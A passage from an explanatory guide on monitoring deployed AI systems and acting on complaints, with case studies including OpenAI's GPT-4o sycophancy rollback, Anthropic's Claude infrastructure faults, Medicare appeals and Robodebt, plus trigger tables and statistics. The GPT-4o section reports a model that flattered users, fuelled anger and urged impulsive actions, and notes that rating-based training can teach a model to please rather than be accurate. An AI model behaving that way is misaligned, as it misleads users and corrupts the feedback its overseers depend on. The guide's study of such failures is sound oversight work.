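Drug regulators review reports of certain events whatever the statistics show. The European Medicines Agency recommends a list of these "designated medical events". Some are on the list because a medicine is usually the cause, and others because they are too serious to miss.

An AI provider could make a similar list. If the hospital's assistant shows a nurse another hospital's patient records, the system is almost certainly at fault, so one report is strong evidence. If a family says a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, the cause may be less clear, but waiting for more cases would be indefensible. The list should be short, because employees who have to escalate every angry message will soon stop reading the messages carefully.

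A report is credible enough for urgent review if it identifies an output or gives a specific account that someone can check. The European Medicines Agency notes that the seriousness of an event has no obvious relation to the chance that a medicine caused it, and that prioritizing every report of a death may produce many false signals. Reviewers can therefore start by reading the logs, and the provider can restrict the system if the logs support the report.

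### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT‑4o update in April 2025, test users approved of the update but expert testers had doubts. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much complaints contributed compared with its other signals, so the case is better evidence that wide use exposes such faults quickly than that complaints alone would.

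An average rating can improve while a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a flattering update leads 100 more people in every 1,000 to click "thumbs up" but encourages five others to act on a harmful impulse. The rating will rise even if all five complain. OpenAI says the real update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People who enjoy being agreed with may not recognise any of this as a fault.

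The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid a thumbs-down by pleasing users instead of making fewer mistakes, which can make the ratings less reliable as a warning of problems. A provider that trains on ratings should therefore keep a separate source of complaints that it doesn't use in training.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one. Announcements help users describe what changed and when. Volunteers' feedback is less reliable, because people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than the average user.

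### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Start | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
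| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The second fault could put a Thai greeting in an English answer. A user would notice this at once, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer might not detect it. Anthropic says its evaluations failed to detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a small decline is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

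The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests among servers. That change had sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

Sorting complaints by server might have revealed the first fault much earlier. Suppose people whose requests went to the wrong servers were ten times as likely to complain. With 0.8% of requests affected, total complaints would rise by only 7%, which would be easy to miss. With 16% affected, they would rise by 144%. But a comparison between servers would show a tenfold difference in both cases. The European Medicines Agency similarly reports that analysing large drug databases by subgroup, such as age group or region, finds more real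 side effects with fewer false signals.

The share of requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to return to the same server. A provider should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests.

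Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. The company promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers.

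In the third fault, a correction hid a deeper cause. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. It removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the root cause. The removal exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

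Complaints again revealed a problem after the first repairs. Anthropic rolled back the faulty code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and rolled the code back there on 12 September. The same day, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had addressed all the causes, and it marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. Five days was a short time to wait for further complaints, since complaints had taken up to eight days to reveal the problem with Opus 3.

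### Few appeals, many reversals

Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people, often require doctors to get approval before providing treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

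Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures don't separate those requests from the ones people handled alone. The figures are still useful for AI because they show that the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of the total. The share of all denials that deserved reversal is 9% if every unappealed denial was right, and 81% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true share is probably between these figures, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, since the original request may have lacked a document.

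An insurer could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers sampled 400 such denials across all the plans and found that 80 were wrong. The error rate would be 20%, give or take four points, or roughly 580,000 to 870,000 wrong denials, which is more than all the appeals corrected.

| Programme and year | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials reversed |
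|---|---|---|
| Government-run Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, six largest insurers | Not given | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes), 2025, large insurers | Not given | 47% |
| Federal insurance marketplace, 2025, large insurers | Not given | 43% |

The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The change from 81% to 67% doesn't show that Medicare Advantage decisions improved, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and gives more weight to those with more members. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

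The rules for appeals also affect the reversal rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the federal marketplace. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may encourage insurers to examine appeals more carefully. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals process was weak.

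A high reversal rate on appeal is a better trigger for an investigation than a high number of appeals. KFF found that in 2024 the insurer Centene denied 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. That reversal rate is a strong reason to examine how Centene makes its initial decisions, even if many of the denials turn out to result from missing documents. Kaiser reversed 51%, but people appealed only 1.6% of its denials, so the lower rate is weak evidence that the rest were right. The provider of an AI system should calculate the reversal rate separately for each version of the system and type of decision, and look for a common cause among the reversed decisions.

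### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the government lost individual appeals but kept using the method that had produced the overturned decisions. Its software used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, to compare the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records.

The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight and calculate that the government had overpaid them. They would then have to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

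In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. His reasoning applied to every debt the Australian government had calculated this way. But the government neither challenged the ruling in court nor ended the scheme, and few other people could learn of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until a court case in November 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million.

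The ruling alone should have triggered corrective action. If an appeal succeeds because someone entered the wrong figure, correcting that case may be enough. But if it succeeds because the method is wrong, the organisation should suspend the method and review every decision that depended on it, including those nobody appealed.

### The right to complain to an authority

People who get nowhere with a provider can go to a public authority. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act complain to the market surveillance authority (*Article 85*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Complainants don't need a special interest or legal standing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so a charity could complain about a hiring tool that hadn't affected it. The right appears to have begun on 2 August 2026, the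 Act's general start date according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it.

The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger here because people can go to court if the regulator doesn't update them within three months. Steptoe likewise describes the AI Act's rights as limited compared with those in other EU laws.

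The complaint also has to allege an infringement of the Act, not just harm. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so a patient can't complain that the hospital's model breaches the accuracy requirement. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that the right to complain leaves other legal remedies in place. For now, a patient or job applicant may do better under data protection or discrimination law.

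Complaints could have more effect on the chatbots that the AI Office supervises. The European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use its powers after an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. For instance, it could demand documents or inspect a company's premises. The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance to open an investigation. There is no minimum number of complaints, so one well-documented case could be enough.

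### Reported misuse of image generators

Since 2 December 2026, some providers have had to act on reports of misuse in order to sell their systems legally. The EU's Digital Omnibus bans systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems not intended for this if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse".

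A provider that blocks most harmful requests but ignores reports about the rest risks selling a banned system. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule doesn't require a minimum number of reports, but it sets no deadline for acting on them. Suppose someone reports an image made with a phrase that gets around a generator's filter. Deleting the image and blocking whoever made it would deal with that case, but other people could still use the phrase. The legislators' explanatory text says providers should take adequate corrective measures when people circumvent the safeguards, which suggests that the provider should repair the filter too. The measures must be reasonable for the system and the way its provider released it. A company that runs its generator on a website can change it for everyone, while one that has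 published its model for download can't repair the copies people already have.

The person shown in an AI-generated image is often not a user of the system, so a complaint button that only account holders can reach would exclude many of the people with most reason to report misuse. Providers need a public form that does not require the victim to know which prompt or system version produced the image.

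### How much weight complaints deserve

The best reason to act on complaints early is that users try far more things than any test covers and can describe faults that nobody has a way to measure. In both the GPT‑4o and Claude cases, the companies' evaluations looked acceptable while users were having problems.

Complaints come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to make them. Suppose a fault harms 100 people in one group and 300 in another group of the same size. If 10% of those harmed in the first group complain, but only 2% in the second, the provider will receive 10 complaints from the first group and 6 from the second. A provider that relies on these counts will focus on the first group, although the fault harmed three times as many people in the second.

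Organised campaigns can further distort the complaint count. A hundred messages about one screenshot are evidence of one bad output, so the provider should count separate outputs and separate users as well as messages. It shouldn't dismiss campaigns, though. People often organise because individual complaints have failed, and a campaign may include the only well-documented account of a real fault.

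A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than a complaint. If one in 100 people harmed by a system complains, there is still about a 5% chance that nobody will complain after 300 people are harmed. For some systems, the share who complain may be close to zero, because a patient whom a hospital's model failed to flag, or an applicant whom a hiring tool ranked too low, usually can't see what happened.

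An increase in complaints should be able to start an investigation by itself, but a lack of complaints should never be a reason to dismiss a warning from another source. The provider should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody complained, with extra cases from groups that rarely complain. A fall in complaints after a repair doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because the people it harmed may have given up or stopped using the system.

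## Combining the signals into one response

The hospital's complaints office, wards, IT department and the analysts who chart the model's errors may each see part of the same fault and consider it too small to act on. The hospital therefore needs a single list of triggers and someone who sees all the reports. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a framework for ethics boards, recommends that a monitoring plan specify what to measure, how often to measure it, who reviews the results, and which thresholds lead to modifying, suspending or ending the use of a system. Such plans seem to be uncommon. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

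### One table for five signals

A few published plans give numerical thresholds. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the UK's Royal College of Radiologists describes an AI tool that detects collapsed lungs. If its rate of disagreement with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor all such detections more closely until it understands why. A threshold like this needs a minimum number of cases, because a rise of that size could easily be chance with 100 cases in each audit but almost certainly would not be with 500.

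*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for updating medical AI that separate the decision about whether a new version is fit for release from the decision about whether the version in use is still safe. A single failed check raises an alarm about the version in use, and a new version must pass every check to receive full approval.

Their settings for a sepsis model, which they call illustrative, also show how a trigger table can leave a gap between levels. If between 30% and 70% of the model's inputs have shifted, a new version needs closer monitoring, and a share above 90% raises the alarm. At 80%, which is in neither range, the step-by-step rules for this model would give full approval to a new version that passed the other checks and would not raise the alarm, even though a smaller shift would have led to closer monitoring. An organisation should test a trigger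 table on values between the levels before using it.

The table below is an illustration for the invented hospital, not a standard. It uses the control limits and definitions from earlier sections.

| Signal | Watch | Investigate | Restrict immediately | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | A week above 10.4% errors | A week above 11.6%, or a CUSUM alarm | A week above 16%, twice the baseline | Clinical lead for the model |
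| Differences between groups | 8 or 9 errors among 50 minority patients in a week | 10 or more errors, or a CUSUM alarm | An error rate four points above other patients' over ten weeks | Clinical lead for the model |
| Security findings | A weakness in a similar product | A credible report about the hospital's own system | Signs of an attack, or a credible report that outsiders can reach patient records | Security officer on duty |
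| Safety incidents | A wrong output that staff caught before it affected care | An unflagged patient who needed emergency treatment within 24 hours | A death or serious injury to which the model may have contributed | Senior doctor on duty |
| Complaints | Two similar complaints in a week | Four similar complaints in a week | A report of grave harm that the logs support, or an appeal showing that the method itself is wrong | Patient safety manager |

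"Restrict" here means to take the narrowest step that contains the harm, such as having a doctor reread one group's records. The people in the last column need authority to take that step alone, because some of these events will happen at night. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends making one person responsible for monitoring. In the hospital, that person should receive every report and approve lifting any restriction. Imposing a restriction would then be easier than lifting one, which is sensible when lifting one by mistake could injure a patient and an unnecessary restriction would only waste a few hours of work.

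### What sets the levels

The right level depends on how much harm the system could do while people investigate, compared with what the restriction would cost. Let q be the probability that the fault is real, n the number of people exposed during the investigation, r the extra chance of harm to each, s the severity of that harm, and c the cost of the restriction in the same units as s. The hospital should restrict the system before it knows the cause if

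q × n × r × s > c

The probability needed to justify action is therefore q = c / (n × r × s). If ten times as many people are exposed, or the harm is ten times as severe, a tenth of the probability is enough. This is why an allegation of one death calls for immediate restriction, while a slight rise in needless flags calls only for monitoring.

Reversibility matters for both the harm and the corrective action. Harm that staff can put right later, such as a delayed letter, is less severe than an injury. A restriction that staff can lift within the hour is less disruptive than a recall, because they can undo it sooner if it was a mistake.

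The harm from losing the system, c, depends mostly on what would replace it. Suspending the model means extra work if nurses can still sort patients by hand, but it could be more dangerous than a 12% error rate if the hospital has let those skills lapse. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) treats monitoring alone as insufficient and calls for fallback methods as well. A hospital that practises its fallback lowers c, so it can act on weaker evidence.

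*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges the severity of a problem in a hospital by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. These criteria cover the harm well, but a team that used only them could switch off a flawed system that was still better than the alternative.

### Which action fits which cause

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, with the choice depending on the level of risk. Risk is a good guide to how quickly the hospital must contain the harm, but the repair has to match the cause.

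| Action | What it can fix or contain | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Closer human review | Errors that a person can recognise in time, whatever the cause | Faults too fast or too numerous to check, such as a data leak |
| Narrower use | A fault confined to one group, task or connection | A fault that also affects the remaining uses |
| Recalibration or a new cut-off | Scores that have become too high or too low overall | A model that ranks the wrong patients as urgent |
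| Rollback | A fault that an update introduced | A fault that the older version shares, or a change in the patients |
| Repair of the inputs | Wrong units, missing fields, misdirected data | A change in which patients need urgent review |
| Retraining | A lasting change in patients or practice, if the labels are sound | Wrong labels, corrupted inputs, an insecure design |
| Redesign | A cause built into the system, such as mixing outside text with instructions | Harm that continues while engineers do the work |
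| Suspension | New harm, for as long as the system is off | Harm from outputs that people have already acted on |
| Withdrawal or recall | A fault that nobody can repair at a reasonable cost | Stolen copies, or copies the provider cannot reach |

For example, the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening tool that began recalling nearly half of all patients, three times as many as before, after a software upgrade to the X-ray system. Rolling back the AI would not have helped, because the AI had not changed. A new cut-off for the upgraded X-ray software returned recalls to the expected level, and the tool still found most cancers.

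The College gives a hypothetical case of narrower use, in which a tool moves urgent head scans to the front of the queue. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report because the tool was designed only for adults. The department keeps the tool for adults, who still benefit from it, and automatically moves every child's head scan to the front. This protects children as long as the software reliably recognises which scans are theirs.

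Sometimes the model doesn't need repair. The misdirected clicks at the Mayo Clinic, for example, called for changes to workflow, training or communication, which the Norwegian Directorate of Health lists as possible corrective actions alongside asking the supplier for an update, phasing out the system or buying another.

The hospital should rule out faulty inputs before retraining the model, because Sadeghian and colleagues consider it an error to adapt a model to corrupted data.

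### A week when the signals disagree

Suppose the hospital records 44 errors in 500 cases in one week, a rate of 8.8%, which is well below even the level for watching. But eight of those errors are among the 50 minority patients, up from five and six in the previous two weeks. Eight is below the level for investigation, and the group's CUSUM is only at 4, while the alarm threshold is 8. In the same week, three families from the minority group complain that a relative with obvious symptoms waited for hours. The hospital usually gets one such complaint every two weeks.

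The good overall figure mostly reflects the other 450 patients, who had 36 errors (8%), so it doesn't justify ignoring the other signals. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that good overall accuracy can also hide a decline at one hospital or with one generation of equipment.

If nothing had changed, chance would produce eight or more errors in the group in 4.4% of weeks, and three or more such complaints in 1.4% of weeks. Neither is enough for an investigation under the table. However, both are unlikely to happen together by luck. Public health departments face a similar problem when clinic visits and sales of medicine both rise slightly, and Burkom, Murphy and colleagues, in *Public Health Monitoring Tools for Multiple Data Streams*, tested ways to combine such evidence. One is Fisher's rule, which adds the logarithms of the probabilities:

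F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the signals are independent and nothing has changed, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For the hospital's two signals, F is 14.7. A value at least this high would occur by chance in only 0.5% of weeks, or about once in 190. That is as rare as ten errors in the minority group, which would start an investigation even without any complaints.

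When the two signals agree, the hospital should also be more confident that there is a fault. Suppose it initially saw a 2% chance of a fault that doubles both the group's error rate and its complaints. Eight errors are about 5.6 times as likely with such a fault as without it, and three complaints about 4.9 times as likely. Either signal alone would raise the probability to about 10%, and both together raise it to about 36%.

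This is enough to justify a narrow restriction. A doctor could reread the records of the group's unflagged patients, about 42 a week, in seven hours. A fault that doubled the group's missed patients would add 0.4 a week. If the hospital considers a missed patient as bad as 100 hours of lost staff time, and rereading catches all the extra ones, then rereading is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is at least 7 / (0.4 × 100), or 17.5%. Neither signal reaches that alone, but both together do. Suspending the model would not be worthwhile if it added 300 hours of work a week, because even a certain fault would do harm equivalent to only 40 hours a week. These decisions depend heavily on the value given to a missed patient. At 1,000 hours, the hospital would reread these records even without a warning.

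The investigators then compare the eight errors with the three complaints. They might find that most involve a translated admission form whose symptoms field no longer reaches the model. They would repair the form and add a check for empty fields rather than retrain the model, because retraining would teach it to manage without information it should have.

### When agreement misleads

The calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If the three complaints concern cases that are also among the eight errors, the hospital has counted the same evidence twice. A shortage of nurses could also lengthen waits and delay the recording of symptoms, raising both complaints and errors even though the model is working as before. When Burkom and colleagues simulated data streams with a correlation of 0.5, Fisher's rule became less sensitive at a given rate of false alarms. They recommend first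 adjusting for known patterns such as season or day of the week.

Combining more signals doesn't always help either. If the hospital added three unremarkable signals, each at a level that chance would exceed half the time, Fisher's result would weaken from 0.5% to about 4%. But a fault in the admission form shouldn't affect security reports, so an unremarkable level of those reports shouldn't weaken the evidence for the fault. Burkom and colleagues found a similar limit. When they added an outbreak to every stream in a set of independent streams, Fisher's rule detected it more often than looking only at the most extreme stream. When the outbreak affected just one stream, combining had no advantage. They therefore recommend keeping the separate alarms as well.

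Extra signals, like extra control charts, bring extra false alarms. If each of the hospital's five signals gave one false alarm in 200 weeks, the hospital would investigate one about every 40 weeks. Adding one combined rule with the same false alarm rate would shorten that to about 33 weeks. If staff instead added such a rule for each of the ten pairs of signals, to check whether the two agreed, they would investigate a false alarm about every 13 weeks. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which signals a plausible fault would move together, such as a group's errors and its complaints.

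A system that combines signals shouldn't aim for alarms that are nearly always right. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes rules that software can check while an AI agent runs, includes a patient-intake example whose target is for clinicians to judge 90% of escalations warranted. Staff could meet this target by escalating only the obvious cases. If the hospital applied the same 90% standard to its alarms, it would ignore a 36% chance that its model was failing minority patients, even though checking takes one doctor seven hours a week.

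### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

Speed is the best argument for automatic shutdown. If the hospital's assistant began sending one patient record per second to an outside address, a security officer who took 30 minutes to respond would stop it after 1,800 records, while an automatic block could stop it after a few. Automatic shutdown also doesn't depend on people who benefit from keeping the system running. The British police chiefs, for example, reversed the higher face-matching threshold because they wanted the leads they were losing under it.

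Automatic shutdown also has serious disadvantages. If a provider served 100 hospitals and switched off the model at any hospital where a minority group had ten errors in a week, it would disable a healthy model at one of them about every 12 days. One fault in the monitoring software could disable all 100 at once. An attacker who knew the rule could trigger it deliberately. Automatic rules also can't respond to problems the software fails to detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

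A person may also have to choose between two bad options. Afdideh and colleagues ran their rules through 11 simulated rounds of updates to a sepsis model. In the last round, the new version found only 43% of sepsis cases, far below the required 65%, and the version already in use had also triggered an alarm. Neither installing the update nor keeping the old model was safe. Software can identify this situation, but whether to use a failing model for another day or have none depends on what staff can do without it.

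*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for coordinating patient care, compromises by using an automated circuit breaker to change how much the AI may do alone, without changing the model. It sends exceptions to a clinician, navigator or pharmacist. It also treats near-total agreement between its AI components as a reason for immediate review, because if a component meant to check another almost never flags a problem, the check may have stopped working.

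Automatic action is easiest to defend when the event is unmistakable and the response is narrow and reversible. Most of the critical events in the intake example from *Policy Cards* are unmistakable and can be recognised without statistics: the agent issues a diagnosis or a prescription by itself, or sorts a patient without vital signs. Software could automatically block the hospital assistant's messages to unfamiliar addresses, while a person decides whether to switch the assistant off. For slower signals, the hospital could set a default. If nobody answers an alarm about the flagging model within four hours, unflagged records from the affected group go to a doctor until somebody does. People still make the judgment, but the model doesn't keep running unchecked because nobody read the alarm.

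People can handle more signals if software ranks them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a national organisation that ranks unusual data for its reviewers instead of sending an alert each time a threshold is crossed. The system covers up to five million data points a day, and in a three-month evaluation reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with alerts. The hospital could rank the items in its "watch" column this way. It should keep fixed triggers for the other columns, because a ranking has a top item even when nothing is wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to act.

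### Fast repair and the evidence

Under Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider's duty to take corrective action after a serious incident can conflict with its duty to preserve evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The conflict arises because many repairs destroy evidence. If engineers retrain the model and overwrite the old version, nobody can rerun a patient injury case on the version involved. A model that learns continuously makes this worse because it keeps changing while people discuss what to do. A generative model may not repeat a harmful answer even if the version is unchanged, so preserving the original output matters as much as preserving the software.

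The wording leaves room for urgent action because it requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission. It also restricts investigations that alter the system, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a rollback made only to protect patients. Relying on that argument would be risky, because Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft more broadly, as a ban on altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities.

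A provider can avoid most of the conflict by taking the steps in the right order. Closer human review and suspension contain the harm without altering the model, so they can start at once. The provider then stops any automatic learning and log deletion, and copies the model, its settings, the inputs and the outputs. Next, it tells the authority what it is about to change, and makes the repair. If the provider already has the copying tools and a contact address ready, these steps might delay the repair by an hour or two. If patients would be in danger during that time and the system cannot be suspended, protecting them should come first, and the provider should record exactly what it changed.

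The copy needs to include organisational context as well as software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also recommends preserving this context, such as approvals, documented safeguards and escalation routes. The hospital's investigators would want to know who approved the translated form and whether anyone had tested it with the model. These records can contain personal data, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

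### Checking that the repair worked

Developers can do part of the check before release. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a routine in which a modified agent writes notes for a set of test cases, and the developers compare its scores with those of earlier versions. Testing on the full set, not just the cases that went wrong, can reveal faults the repair introduced.

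A provider should compare each update with a fixed reference as well as the previous version. If it accepts any update that loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a check. Afdideh and colleagues prevent this by also comparing each new version with the first one that received full approval.

Rerunning old cases shows whether outputs have changed, but not whether they have improved. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Only confirmed diagnoses or expert review could show which version was right.

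The remaining evidence has to come from live cases. Suppose the hospital's error rate had risen to 10% and it wants to know whether a repair has brought it back to 8%. It should assume that the repair failed until the data show otherwise. If it accepts a 5% chance of passing a failed repair and wants an 80% chance of passing a successful one, the number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.10 − 0.08)]² ≈ 1,300

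The repair passes if the hospital finds no more than about 112 errors in those 1,300 cases. It would expect 130 errors at a 10% error rate and 104 at 8%. A larger fault is much quicker to rule out.

| Error rate if the repair has failed | Labelled cases needed | Time for all patients | Time for minority patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,300 | under 3 weeks | about half a year |
| 12% | about 360 | under 1 week | about 7 weeks |
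| 16% | about 110 | 2 days | just over 2 weeks |

The hospital could therefore find out within about two weeks whether repairing the admission form had ended a doubling of errors among minority patients. It would need half a year to rule out a remaining error rate of 10%. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the hospital has to add four weeks to every figure. It could have a doctor keep rereading the group's records until the repair passes the two-week check, then end the rereading but keep counting errors. A successful repair fails the check one time in five, so after a failed check the hospital has reason to collect more data before starting another repair. It should plan the second check in advance, because testing again each week until the model passes would let more failed repairs through.

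Waiting to see whether the alarm returns is a much weaker check. If the error rate stayed at 10%, the hospital's three-sigma chart would have about a 70% chance of raising no alarm for three weeks. Comparing the repaired model with the week that set off the alarm is also misleading. That alarm needs at least 59 errors, while a model with a true rate of 10% averages 50 a week, so the next week will usually look better even if nobody has repaired anything.

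There is little evidence about how quickly organisations respond. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" means within 24 hours, but this deadline doesn't show how quickly deployers actually do so. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement observes that most health organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards. With an audit every three months, a fault that begins at a random time waits more than six weeks on average before anyone looks for it.

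Evidence about failed repairs comes mainly from individual cases, such as Waymo's school-bus update and Microsoft's successive fixes to Copilot. These cases show that a first repair often needs checking by someone who didn't make it, but they don't show how often repairs fail, since successful repairs rarely make the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. The hospital could count every affected patient when it measures harm, but reopen the old case when the same cause returns. A returning fault should also move one column to the right in the trigger table, so that two similar complaints about the admission form would start an investigation instead of going on the watch list.
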